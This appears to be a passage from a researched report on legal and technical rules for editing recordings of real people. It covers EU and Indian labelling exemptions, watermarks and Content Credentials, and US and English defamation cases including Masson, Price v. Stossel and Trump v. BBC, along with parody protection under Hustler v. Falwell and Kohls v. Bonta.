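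Without exceptions, this broad definition would cover almost every edited video. One exception covers routine or good-faith editing, such as formatting, colour correction, noise reduction, transcription or compression. Nishith Desai Associates, an Indian law firm, explains that the edit must not materially alter or misrepresent the "substance or context" of the original. Another covers the good-faith preparation of documents and training materials, but not false records such as fake certificates or forged IDs.

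The Indian exception for editing thus seems to depend on both the editor's good faith and the edit's effect, whereas the EU's depends on effect alone. Good faith is harder for a tool to check than effect. But the reference to context is useful, because cutting a reporter's question from an interview may misrepresent what the speaker was replying to even if every word of the answer stays the same.

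### Four edits compared

The table applies these rules to four edits of a recording of a real person. The Commission explicitly addresses noise removal, minor speed changes and substantial facial modification, and India's exception explicitly mentions noise reduction. The other answers are inferences from the rules' wording. The answers in the EU columns are for edits made with AI, and those in the label column are also only for professional use.

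| Edit | News agencies | EU hidden mark | EU visible label | India's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | Allowed for hums, clicks and similar faults | Exempt if the meaning is unchanged | Not needed | Exempt |
| Speeding up by 5 percent | Allowed only if it leaves the content unaltered | Probably exempt | Probably not needed | Probably exempt |
| Disguising a witness's voice | Practice probably varies | Unclear | Needed if people would take the new voice for the real one | Probably exempt if the audience knows |
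| Changing a facial expression | Forbidden | Needed if substantial | Needed if it looks genuine | Needed if it misrepresents the person |

Removing noise is the easiest case, but software may remove sounds that viewers wouldn't consider noise. If a crowd boos throughout a minister's speech, a voice-isolation filter may remove the booing, and viewers would conclude that the speech was well received. That alters the content, so neither the Associated Press's permission nor the EU's exemption would cover it. When a user asks to "clean up the audio" of a public event, a tool could remove hum and wind but keep the crowd, unless the user specifically asks otherwise. Courts have a further concern about enhanced recordings, because even an honest improvement can affect how jurors weigh the evidence.

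A 5 percent speed-up shortens a 60-second clip to about 57 seconds and raises a speaker's rate from 160 to 168 words a minute. If the editor doesn't correct the pitch, the voice rises by 0.84 semitones. European television stations routinely sped up films by about 4 percent to fit their broadcast standard, and few viewers noticed. A 5 percent change looks like a "minor" adjustment, but the Commission gives no numerical threshold, and the experiments on perceived age, which found an effect at 10 percent, didn't test 5 percent. Relying on the exemption should be safe for a cooking lesson and somewhat less safe for a clip posted to show how sharp an elderly candidate is.

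The rules don't fit disguised voices well. The Commission exempts blurred faces, and the exemption arguably extends to disguised voices because they serve the same purpose. But an AI tool that replaces a witness's voice with a new one generates speech that nobody recorded. The Online News Association notes that news organisations already differ on whether to obscure faces, and they probably differ on voices too. Telling the audience solves most of the problem. A caption such as "voice altered to protect the speaker" does not harm the witness, and viewers are used to it. An obviously artificial voice also makes the change clear, but a simple pitch shift protects the witness poorly because anyone can reverse it.

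Changing an expression is the clearest case for disclosure. If an editor adds a slight smile to a politician listening to a bereaved parent, the change may affect only a few hundred pixels, but viewers would think much worse of the politician. The Commission's general test depends on meaning, so the smile should count as a "substantial facial modification", though a developer could misread that phrase as referring to the size of the edit. Opening one cousin's eyes in a wedding photo is also a facial edit, but nobody will think worse of the cousin, and a family that makes the picture for itself has no labelling duty under Article 50(4).

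### What labels, watermarks and Content Credentials lose

Audiences can learn about an edit from a label they see or hear, or from hidden data that their software reads. The EU code offers an icon with the letters "AI" as a visible label. According to Orrick, signatories must show this icon or an equivalent at the start of a video, after interruptions and at regular intervals, and must begin audio-only deepfakes with a short spoken disclaimer. A label that is part of the picture remains when the file is saved again with different compression, and it appears in screenshots unless someone crops it out. A spoken disclaimer at the start is lost when someone cuts a clip from the middle. If the label is only text that a website displays beside the video, downloaded copies won't have it.

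Content Credentials are a record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file as metadata (information stored alongside the picture or sound) under an open standard called C2PA. The editing tool writes the record, computes a hash (a short code that changes if the content changes) and signs both with a secret key. Anyone's software can later recompute the hash and check the signature to detect whether someone has changed the picture or the record. The EU code's term for this metadata, "tamper-evident", is more accurate than "tamperproof", the term used by the ITU (the United Nations agency for telecommunications), because anyone can delete the record.

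Re-encoding a file changes its data, so the old hash in its Content Credentials no longer matches. Software that supports the standard can write a new record that refers to the old one, but a lot of software drops the record. A screenshot is a new file and doesn't inherit the record. To limit these losses, the European Commission's code requires signatories to preserve, where feasible, any metadata marks they find on files that users upload. Signatories must also prohibit users from intentionally removing the marks.

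An invisible watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. In a simple design, the tool makes some pixels slightly lighter and others slightly darker in a secret pattern, and a detector measures how closely a file matches that pattern. Re-encoding blurs the pattern but usually leaves enough of it to detect, and a screenshot copies the pattern along with the pixels. But heavy compression, tight cropping or a change of speed can weaken or misalign the pattern until the detector misses it. A watermark also holds much less information than metadata, and often shows only that a particular company's AI was involved.

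The code requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio and video that people can share online, because one may survive where the other fails. Even together they are imperfect. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, writes that no current technology is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, the four qualities that the AI Act asks for. For now, a fact-checker with an unmarked screenshot has to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a shared way of directing people to the right detector.

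A missing mark doesn't prove that a recording is unedited, since ordinary editing software need not add one and people can remove the marks that AI tools add. Even when a mark is present, it may not help viewers much, because "AI" could mean that a tool sharpened the picture or that it invented the speech. The code encourages companies to record what kind of edit their system made, such as removing an object, but doesn't require it. For a slowed clip, "played at 75 percent speed" would be far more useful than "AI", because viewers could allow for the change or find the original. Still, the experiment with speed stamps on basketball fouls suggests that such a label might not fully correct their impression.

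### Disclosure in the 2026 midterms

By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had found 220 video ads in the 2026 US midterm elections that were made at least partly with AI. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70 percent of them did not disclose the use of AI.

This doesn't mean that 70 percent of the videos were deceptive. Some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. The figure could also be too low. Ads that disclose their use of AI are easy to count, but researchers have to recognise undisclosed ones by eye and have probably missed some. The count stops more than three weeks before election day, and it gives a video that few people saw the same weight as one that ran for weeks.

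Disclosure rules in the US vary by state, and a federal court has blocked a California law that would have required labels on political parody. The EU's rule would cover more than deepfakes of candidates, because the European Commission counts people and events that could plausibly exist as "existing". A realistic AI-generated scene of an invented crime-ridden street could therefore need a label even though it shows no real person or place.

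### Edits that change more than was asked

All these rules assume that the person editing a recording knows what has changed, which is often untrue with AI tools. Conventional editing software that adds a logo to a photo changes only the pixels under the logo, but many generative tools redraw the whole picture. A user who checks that the logo is there may not notice the other changes.

In the summer of 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photo of seized drugs on Facebook, and residents noticed that the writing on some of the packaging was gibberish. The department at first insisted that the photo was not AI-generated. It then apologised and explained that an officer had used an AI tool to add the department's badge, and that the tool had also altered the packaging and other details without anyone at the department noticing. It invited local television stations to film the actual items.

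The officer's request was innocent, and the badge misled nobody. The unrequested changes were more serious because they altered a picture of evidence in a criminal case, though the department still had the actual items. The false denial probably did more damage than the edit, but it was an easy mistake because the officer had started with a real photo and asked only for a badge.

A tool can prevent much of this by keeping the original pixels wherever the user didn't ask for a change. Let M be 1 inside the area to be edited and 0 everywhere else. For each pixel, the tool then computes:

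result = M × edited + (1 − M) × original

Limiting an edit to a chosen area leaves the rest of the frame identical to the original. For requests that affect the whole frame, such as brightening a dark room, the tool could instead compare the original with the edited version and warn the user about changes to faces or writing. For speech, it could transcribe the recording before and after the edit and flag any word that differs.

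In August 2025 the BBC reported that YouTube had been using AI to enhance some people's videos without telling them or asking permission. The musician Rick Beato thought his hair looked strange and he almost seemed to be wearing makeup. Another musician, Rhett Shull, complained that the result looked AI-generated and misrepresented him to his audience. YouTube said it was experimenting on some Shorts, its short vertical videos, with "traditional machine learning" to reduce blur and noise and improve clarity, much as a phone does while recording.

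On that description, most of the changes would fall within the EU's exemption for standard editing, because noise reduction and sharpening don't normally change a video's meaning. But viewers who thought Shull's videos looked artificial might conclude that he had started using AI to make them, which was false and mattered to his reputation. An exemption from marking also doesn't mean that the person in the video has agreed to the edit. A developer who applies such a filter by default should tell users about it and let them turn it off.

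## When does an edited recording defame the person in it?

The person in a recording can sue over an edit even if it needs no label. Under US defamation law, much as under the EU's marking rules, the main issue is whether the edit changed the meaning, but the person suing must also show fault and usually harm. American courts developed this test in cases about printed quotations and ordinary cutting, so applying it to AI edits takes some guesswork.

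### The elements of a claim

Each state defines defamation for itself, but a claimant generally has to prove four things:

- **A false statement of fact about the claimant.** A realistic recording can make one without any narration, because viewers take it as showing that the person spoke these words in this way. They don't take an obvious joke as fact, which is why the parody in *Hustler v. Falwell* wasn't libel.
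- **Publication.** The defendant communicated the statement to at least one person other than the claimant. Sending a clip to a single colleague is enough.
- **Damage to reputation.** For some accusations, such as serious crime or unfitness for one's job, many states presume the damage.
- **Fault.** A private person usually has to show only that the defendant was careless about the truth.

Public officials and other public figures must prove "actual malice", not just carelessness. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for the truth by publishing it while seriously doubting it. Despite the name, actual malice doesn't require spite, and an editor who detests a politician but honestly believes a clip is fair doesn't have it. The evidence must also be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

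The same misleading clip is therefore riskier for an editor if it shows a school bus driver than if it shows a senator.

### Changed words and changed meaning

*Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) is the main authority on altered quotations. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after he turned against Freud's theories. The journalist Janet Malcolm taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him and wrote an unflattering profile. Masson sued over six passages that she had put in quotation marks but that did not match the tapes. The lower courts dismissed the case, but the U.S. Supreme Court revived it.

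The Court reasoned that readers usually take quotation marks to mean the speaker's own words, or very nearly, and that Malcolm's article gave no hint otherwise. A made-up quotation can hurt someone by attributing a false factual claim to them, or by suggesting a bad trait or an attitude they don't have.

The Court held that deliberately altering a quotation doesn't amount to knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. It rejected Masson's argument that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar or syntax should count, since even a reporter with a tape has to punctuate and tidy up rambling speech. Libel law already overlooked minor inaccuracies if a statement was substantially true, meaning that its gist was right.

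It also rejected the lower court's rule, which had protected Malcolm, that a writer may alter a quotation if the result is a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Writers need that freedom when they openly interpret an ambiguous source, but quotation marks mean that the writer is reporting the speaker's words. This reasoning seems at least as strong for video, since few viewers think of footage as somebody's interpretation.

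Three of the passages show how the test works:

| Malcolm's version | What Masson said on tape | Material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues treated him like an "intellectual gigolo" | They saw him as "a private asset but a public liability" | Yes, though state law decides whether it is defamatory |
| He would have made Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | The library was priceless; elsewhere, he spoke of having "great parties" there | Yes, a jury could find |
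| He changed his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |

A fourth passage is the closest to a video edit, because Masson's complaint was about a cut. An official at the Archives had urged him to keep quiet about being fired, saying that silence was the honourable course and that the Archives might take him back one day. Masson commented that the official "had the wrong man". Malcolm left out the part about taking him back, so Masson seemed to be saying that he was the wrong man to ask for honourable behaviour. The Court thought a jury could find that the cut had changed the meaning.

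Masson still lost. In 1994 a jury decided that two of the quotations were false, but it did not find that Malcolm had acted with actual malice.

### Exact words in a false context

Frederick Price was a television evangelist who preached that God rewards believers with wealth. In March 2007 the ABC programme *20/20* said that Price "boasts" and cut to a clip of him saying he had seven luxury cars, a helicopter, a private jet, a yacht worth $6 million and a mansion with 25 rooms. He had said every word in a sermon, while speaking as an imaginary man who was rich but spiritually unfulfilled. ABC apologised on air in May and said it had thought he was talking about himself.

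The trial court dismissed Price's claim, concluding that the clip was substantially true because he was rich. He had a $4.6 million house and a Rolls-Royce, flew in his church's Gulfstream jet and had talked publicly about his prosperity.

The federal appeals court for the western states reversed that decision in *Price v. Stossel*. Judge Schroeder (2010) wrote that when a broadcaster presents words as a quotation, a court has to compare them with what the speaker actually said. The trial court had erred by comparing the clip with facts about Price, such as how many cars he owned. The appeals court found that the missing context had materially changed the meaning of his words.

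Suppose a politician says "my opponent claims I took bribes" and an editor keeps only "I took bribes". Under *Price*, the clip is a false quotation even if the politician did take bribes, because the politician never confessed. A guilty politician might find it hard to show damage, which is a separate element of defamation.

ABC objected that the court should have considered Price's many other public remarks about his wealth. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the network argued that the judges had misapplied *Masson*, but the court refused to rehear the case. ABC had a point, because people who had already heard Price talk proudly about his money may not have thought less of him after the clip. But his earlier remarks are better treated as evidence about damage than about falsity, since otherwise a broadcaster could invent quotations for anyone with a known opinion.

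The court addressed only falsity, not damages or intent, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Price v. Stossel* (2010). ABC's lawyers had deliberately limited their motion to falsity, so the network did not have to hand over evidence about its intent. If ABC had honestly misunderstood the sermon, Price would have struggled to prove actual malice.

### Trump v. BBC

A federal court in Florida is now considering a more serious edit. On 28 October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast the documentary *Trump: A Second Chance?* It included 12 seconds of the speech Donald Trump gave on 6 January 2021, before his supporters stormed the Capitol. Viewers heard him say that they would walk to the Capitol, that he would be there with them, and that "we fight like hell".

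The editor had joined three quotations from two sections of the speech (Lawless, 2026, *Trump's lawsuit against the BBC will to go to trial in 2027*). *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC*, by the law professor Turley (2026), compares the clip with the original words, which came 55 minutes apart. Trump first said the crowd would walk to the Capitol to "cheer on our brave senators and congressmen and women", and later talked about fighting because something was "really wrong".

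The editor also left out Trump's remark that the crowd would march "peacefully and patriotically". Turley, who supports the claim, places the remark less than a minute after the "fight like hell" passage. In transcripts of the speech, it comes shortly after the earlier section, in the stretch that the BBC cut. That position makes the omission more important, because the missing words qualified the march that viewers heard him announce.

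Trump has also said that AI generated words he never spoke. Sanders (2026), in *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition*, calls this false. The clip is a cheapfake made by ordinary splicing, but the legal test would be the same if AI had generated it.

The BBC apologised for the edit but denied defaming Trump. Its head and its top news executive resigned. Trump sued in December 2025, seeking $5 billion for defamation and another $5 billion for unfair trade practices. On 10 November 2026, Judge Jeffrey Kuntz let the defamation claim proceed. He dismissed the trade practices claim because the documentary wasn't commercial speech, according to Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026).

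Judge Kuntz did not rule on the merits, according to ABC News' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026). At this stage, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they plausibly amount to defamation.

The BBC called the clip ordinary editing to condense a 70-minute speech. Kuntz replied that the edit was "creating something different than what was stated", and that the distance between the two remarks itself suggested the BBC knew or should have known this. He wrote that the editing alone might make actual malice plausible.

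The inference is reasonable, since whoever joined the passages must have known Trump hadn't said them together. The BBC can't say it misunderstood the splice, as ABC could with the Price clip. But someone can know that two remarks were far apart and still sincerely believe that joining them captures the gist of the speech. Trump will have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for the documentary didn't believe this or had serious doubts about it. General hostility to him at the BBC won't be enough, although Kuntz said ill will can count alongside other evidence.

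On 1 December the BBC formally answered the complaint, arguing that any implications of the clip "are true or substantially true", including that the speech helped incite the riot (Klasfeld, 2026, *BBC calls its portrayal of Trump’s Jan. 6 speech ‘accurate’*). The BBC is trying to question Jack Smith, the former special counsel who investigated Trump and concluded that Trump caused the violence.

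If the court treats the clip as a quotation and follows *Price*, it will compare those 12 seconds with the speech, and Smith's evidence about whether Trump caused the riot will matter much less. But if the claim is that the clip implied he incited a riot, the BBC can defend itself by using that evidence to show that he did. *Price* isn't binding in Florida, so the judge could take either approach.

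The BBC also argues that the documentary portrayed the speech itself accurately. This argument fits the *Masson* test better, because a jury could decide that the whole speech urged the crowd to march and fight, much as the clip did. But it is harder to win because the BBC apologized and because its version left out the word "peacefully" and Trump's stated reason for the walk.

Damage is probably the weakest part of Trump's case. Reed (2026), in *Judge rebukes Trump lawyers for deposition caveat in BBC lawsuit*, summarises the BBC's points: Trump won the election a week later, carried Florida by 13 points and had already been indicted over his efforts to overturn the 2020 result. The BBC also says that nobody could watch the documentary on BritBox, its US streaming service. Trump's lawyers say that people in Florida could, and that others could reach the BBC's British service through a VPN,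 which disguises a user's location.

Sanders reports that the trial is now set for 3 May 2027 in Fort Lauderdale. A different judge had provisionally chosen 15 February 2027. EconoTimes' *Trump’s BBC Defamation Case Gets a New Deposition Deadline* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, describes 3 May as the day by which both sides must be ready, so the trial could start later. It might also never happen. Trump has to answer the BBC's questions under oath by 22 January, and Kuntz has said he will do so "if this lawsuit is to continue".

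### Slowed speech and changed voices

No US court appears to have decided a defamation claim based only on a change of speed or pitch, but such a claim could succeed by analogy with *Price*. ABC broadcast Price's exact words, and the clip was potentially false because of what viewers would understand from it. If a slowed clip makes viewers think a sober speaker was drunk at a public event, the edit has changed the recording's meaning much for the worse. *Masson* recognised that a false quotation can injure someone by suggesting a bad trait, and slurred speech can do the same.

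A defendant would have some good replies. *Masson* and *Price* concerned the meaning of a speaker's words, and slowing a clip doesn't change what the words mean. The accusation of drunkenness is only implied, and courts are wary of implied defamation when the claimant is a public figure. Some require evidence that the publisher intended or endorsed the implication. A caption calling the speaker drunk would be such evidence, but the page that spread the Pelosi video used a neutral caption.

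Smaller edits make weaker defamation claims. Making a speaker sound a few years older hardly damages most people's reputations, though it could hurt a candidate whose mental fitness is in dispute. Lowering the pitch alone may even flatter the speaker, who would then have no defamation claim.

Fault is also harder to infer than in the BBC case. Anyone who slows a clip and corrects the pitch knows that the person didn't speak at that speed, but so does the English teacher who slows it for learners and doesn't intend to mislead anyone. The claimant would have to show that the editor knew, or strongly suspected, that viewers would be misled. People who share the clip believing it's genuine don't have actual malice, so a politician has a claim only against the editor, who may be anonymous.

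A private person would probably have the strongest claim. If a parent slowed a video of a school bus driver to make the driver seem drunk at work and sent it to other parents, the driver would only need to prove carelessness. Many states would also presume damage, because the accusation concerns the driver's fitness for the job.

### A real quotation from an artificial Schumer

In October 2025, during a federal government shutdown, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released an ad in which an AI likeness of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said this to *Punchbowl News*, which printed it, but the footage was fabricated. A small label in the corner disclosed the use of AI.

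No court appears to have ruled on the ad, so this too is reasoning by analogy. The words match the printed quotation, so a claim based on altered words would fail. Schumer would have a better argument about context, as in *Price*. In the interview, he went on to explain that his party had prepared for a fight over health care. The ad repeated the one sentence and made him smile, so viewers might conclude that he was enjoying other people's hardship.

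Schumer would still have a difficult case. The Republicans could say that the sentence expressed satisfaction in print too, and politicians routinely accuse each other of exploiting a crisis. They knew the footage was fake, but that doesn't prove they thought it misrepresented what he meant. The ad could therefore make viewers think they had watched Schumer speak, yet not defame him. Disclosure rules deal with that kind of deception more directly, because they don't depend on damage to anyone's reputation.

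### English law

Defamation is easier to prove in England in some respects. Claimants don't have to prove that a statement is false, because a defendant who relies on truth has to prove that it is substantially true. Public figures don't have to prove actual malice either, although a publisher has a defence if it reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest. But the Defamation Act 2013 requires claimants to show that the publication caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. They also normally have only one year to sue, and that deadline had passed for the *Panorama* broadcast when Trump threatened legal action in November 2025.

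In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, rejected a defamation claim by two soap opera actors. A newspaper had printed pictures of their faces on the bodies of people in pornographic poses, with an article explaining that the makers of a computer game had created the images without the actors' consent. The judges accepted that some people would look only at the pictures, but rejected the claim because an ordinary reader would have read the article as well as the headlines and pictures.

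A prominent caption saying that a clip has been slowed down could therefore protect its publisher in England, even if some viewers ignore the caption. It wouldn't necessarily protect someone who reposts the clip without the caption, because a court must judge each new publication in its own context.

### What could a toolmaker be liable for?

A company that only supplies an editing tool has several defences in the US. One is that the tool normally returns the file to the user, who knows it has been altered, and the damaging publication happens when the user posts it.

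Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provided. It doesn't protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the unlawful content. A company whose tool generates a slurred voice would have a weaker claim to protection than one whose tool slows a clip by exactly the amount requested, because slowing a clip adds very little new content. Courts haven't settled how this distinction applies to generative AI.

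Fault would be another obstacle. In the BBC case, Kuntz noted that actual malice must be "brought home" to the person responsible for the publication. If a model carried out a request that no employee saw, it is unclear whose state of mind would count. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, and the court found neither negligence nor actual malice. An edited video is different because the user may intend to show it to people who will believe it.

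A developer's position would be worse if its system had received a request such as "make her sound drunk, and make it look real", because the request is a written record of what the user wanted. If the developer knew that people regularly used its tool this way and did nothing, a claimant might argue that it was reckless. A private claimant would need to show only that the developer was careless, assuming that section 230 didn't block the claim.

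Agents raise a harder problem because they can choose the edit. If a user asks for a 12-second highlight of a 70-minute speech, an agent might join two remarks made 55 minutes apart, as the BBC's editor did. A user who hasn't watched the whole speech could post the clip without knowing that it is misleading, and so without actual malice. The developer may not have known either, which could leave a defamed politician with nobody to sue successfully. An agent could avoid most of this problem by putting a visible break between the remarks, such as a brief fade to black.

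## When is an altered recording protected as satire or parody?

An editor who makes a politician sound drunk has a good defence to a defamation claim if no reasonable viewer would take the result as fact. In the US this defence rests on the First Amendment, which can also protect the edit from a state's deepfake law because it limits what legislatures can ban and what labels they can require.

### Hustler v. Falwell

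In November 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement for Campari, a liqueur whose real advertisements had celebrities talk about their "first time" drinking it. In the parody, the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom of the page labeled it a parody that was not to be taken seriously.

Falwell sued, and the jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the page as describing actual facts about him. But it awarded him damages for intentional infliction of emotional distress, a separate claim that doesn't depend on a false statement. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned that award. It held that public figures can't win damages for distress over such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual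 malice, the same level of fault they must prove for libel.

The Court reasoned that "outrageousness" is too subjective a standard, because jurors could use it to punish opinions they disliked. Political cartoonists have long tried to hurt their subjects, so an edit doesn't lose protection just because it is cruel. Protection depends on whether people could reasonably understand the edit as stating actual facts about the person.

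The ruling covered public figures, so a teenager whose classmates circulate a humiliating edit may still have a claim for emotional distress, even if everyone knows the edit is fake.

### How courts recognise a joke

Courts ask what a reasonable viewer would conclude from the whole piece in its setting, so a joke can be protected even if some people believe it. In 2011 *Esquire*'s politics blog published an invented story that a publisher had withdrawn and pulped a new book questioning Barack Obama's birth certificate. Some readers believed it and contacted the publisher. A federal appeals court still ruled for *Esquire* in *Farah v. Esquire* (2013), relying on the story's outlandish details, its "humor" tag, and the magazine's long history of satire.

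Exaggeration helps a satirist because it makes the literal claim hard to believe. Slowing a recording a lot can therefore be legally safer than slowing it slightly. At half speed, with the voice an octave too low, a politician sounds ridiculous and most listeners will guess that the recording was slowed, but at three-quarter speed with the pitch corrected, the same politician may just sound unwell.

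The Pelosi video would probably fail the test, because it showed a real event at a believable speed and nothing in the post suggested a joke. Giuliani later called it a "caricature", but that wouldn't help much, since viewers couldn't tell it was one when they watched it. Kimmel's slowed clip of Trump has a much better claim to protection because of its comedy setting.

An altered image shared as a private joke can also be defamatory. In *Kiesau v. Bantz* (2004), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a defamation verdict against a sheriff's deputy who had altered a photo of a colleague to make her appear to be exposing her breasts, then emailed it to others. The picture contained nothing to show recipients that the scene was impossible.

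### Parody as a copyright defence

Parody also matters in US copyright law, which protects the owner of the footage rather than the person in it. The leading case, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), concerned the rap group 2 Live Crew's version of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Supreme Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright owner. Courts weigh the purpose of the new work, the nature of the original, how much the new work takes from it, and the effect on the original's market.

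A parody has to borrow from a work to mock it. Satire that uses a work to mock something else needs a better reason for borrowing, because the satirist could have made the point without it. If a comedian slows down a television network's interview to ridicule the politician being interviewed, the network's footage isn't the target, so the argument for fair use is weaker. It may still succeed, especially if the clip is short and doesn't compete with the network's programme.

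This difference between parody and satire hardly matters in defamation law. Copyright and defamation claims are also independent. A licence from the network doesn't stop the politician from suing for defamation, and a clip that defames nobody can still infringe the network's copyright.

### The Kamala Harris video

On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the video used an altered version of Harris's voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire" and say she had spent four years learning from "the ultimate deep state puppet".

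Elon Musk shared the video on X the same day, and Kohls said Musk's post received more than 100 million views. California governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". On 17 September, Newsom signed two bills on deceptive election media, AB 2839 and AB 2655, and Kohls sued that day.

AB 2839 applied to people who distributed election material. To break its main rule on candidates, a recording had to meet several conditions:

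- It was an advertisement or other communication about an election.
- Someone had digitally created or modified it so that a reasonable person would wrongly think it was authentic.
- It showed a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate had not said or done, and was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning.
- The distributor acted knowingly and with actual malice.
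- They distributed it within 120 days before an election in California.

Similar rules covered election officials and voting equipment. The law didn't require the use of AI, so in principle it could cover a cheapfake. It exempted minor changes that didn't affect the meaning, such as adjusting brightness or the volume of background noise. The California Attorney General's *Opposition to Plaintiff’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) gave examples of edits that nobody would believe, including Harris's face on Superman's body and Trump crossing the Delaware in George Washington's place.

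Satire and parody that looked authentic were legal only with a label, which had to stay on screen for the whole video in text at least as large as any other text in it. Anyone who received an unlawful recording could sue the distributor for damages, even if they weren't the person shown.

### Why the judge struck down AB 2839

On 2 October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839 while the case continued. He accepted that deepfakes were a serious risk but called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He left in place a rule requiring audio-only recordings to include spoken disclosures at the start, at the end and every two minutes. Neither side had specifically challenged that rule, and Mendez thought it looked reasonable.

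Mendez made his final ruling on 29 August 2025, in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. By then the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the lawyer and commentator Kelly Chang Rickert had joined the case. Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would work.

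Mendez applied this test because AB 2839 singled out speech about elections and treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than ordinary speakers. The law also punished fakes that made a candidate look bad but not those that made one look good, which he considered viewpoint discrimination.

California compared AB 2839 to defamation law, which also punishes only harmful falsehoods. But a defamation claimant generally has to show injury to their own reputation, whereas AB 2839 let almost anyone sue over a recording that was "likely" to do harm. The distinction is convincing because an opposing campaign's supporters could have used the law to file many lawsuits against a satirist.

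Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. He mentioned the 2024 robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary. But he thought the state had less restrictive options. It could have banned only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or let only the injured candidate sue. It could also have relied on fact-checking, including X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts.

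Mendez also found AB 2839 too vague. A satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders could offend some voters and please others, so its maker can't easily predict whether it will "harm" the candidate's chances. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, the lawyer wouldn't take a position. This damaged the state's defense because the video had prompted the law.

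In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez reasoned that the First Amendment protects many deliberate falsehoods about politics, unless they cause a kind of harm that the law already recognises, such as defamation. The ruling therefore protects some deceptive edits that aren't satire. It doesn't establish that the Harris video passes the *Hustler* test, and Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' videos for authentic recordings. Harris could still have sued for defamation, but she would have had to prove actual malice and persuade a court that viewers would believe she had called herself a diversity hire.

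### Would a label spoil the joke?

Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Parody often imitates something closely at first, so that the audience gradually realises what is wrong with it. A notice in the first second gives away the parody. In Kohls's case, the notice would also have covered the whole frame, because its size depended on the largest text in the video.

The judge also objected that the state would be dictating part of what a comedian says. US courts are suspicious of laws that compel speech, even when the required statement is true, and they presume that speakers know best how to make their own point.

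California's best argument was that a video can be reposted without its title. Kohls had called his video a parody, but Musk's post mentioned neither that nor the altered voice. The state argued that a disclosure within the video would have reached everyone who saw Musk's post. It also doubted that corrections could undo the effect of a convincing fake, and described the disclosure as a factual statement that nobody could dispute.

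The Harris video suggests that some labels do little harm to a joke. Kohls put "PARODY" in the title, and MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* notes that the YouTube copy also carries the notice "altered or synthetic content". Both labels sit outside the picture, though, and the state was right that titles get lost. A small mark in the corner would have met that concern without hiding the video, but AB 2839 required something much more intrusive.

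Mendez wrote in 2024 that sufficiently narrow labelling rules might be constitutional, which could allow such a mark. In 2025, California asked him to delete the font-size rule and keep the rest of the parody label requirement. He refused, partly because the ban on deceptive material had already been struck down, so comedians would have needed a label while people who made serious fakes would not. Requiring labels on all realistic fakes would avoid that problem, but it would still compel speech. The EU, by contrast, requires disclosure even for evident satire, though in a lighter form.

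### AB 2655 fell for a different reason

AB 2655 would have required large online platforms, rather than the people who posted, to remove some deceptive election content, label other content and give users a way to report it. The video platform Rumble and Musk's company X challenged the law alongside the satirists.

Judge Mendez struck down the law because section 230 doesn't let states hold platforms liable for their users' posts. He entered judgment on 20 August 2025 without deciding whether the law also violated the First Amendment, according to the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) by Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents the platform and the satirists. The state then agreed not to enforce the law against any online service, so he didn't rule on the satirists' objections either.

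California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the court that decided *Price v. Stossel*, and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The challengers replied in March. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, so it won't settle whether a state can require labels on parody. The judges could uphold the decision under section 230 alone, but the challengers have also asked them to find that the law violates the First Amendment.

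### Other states' laws

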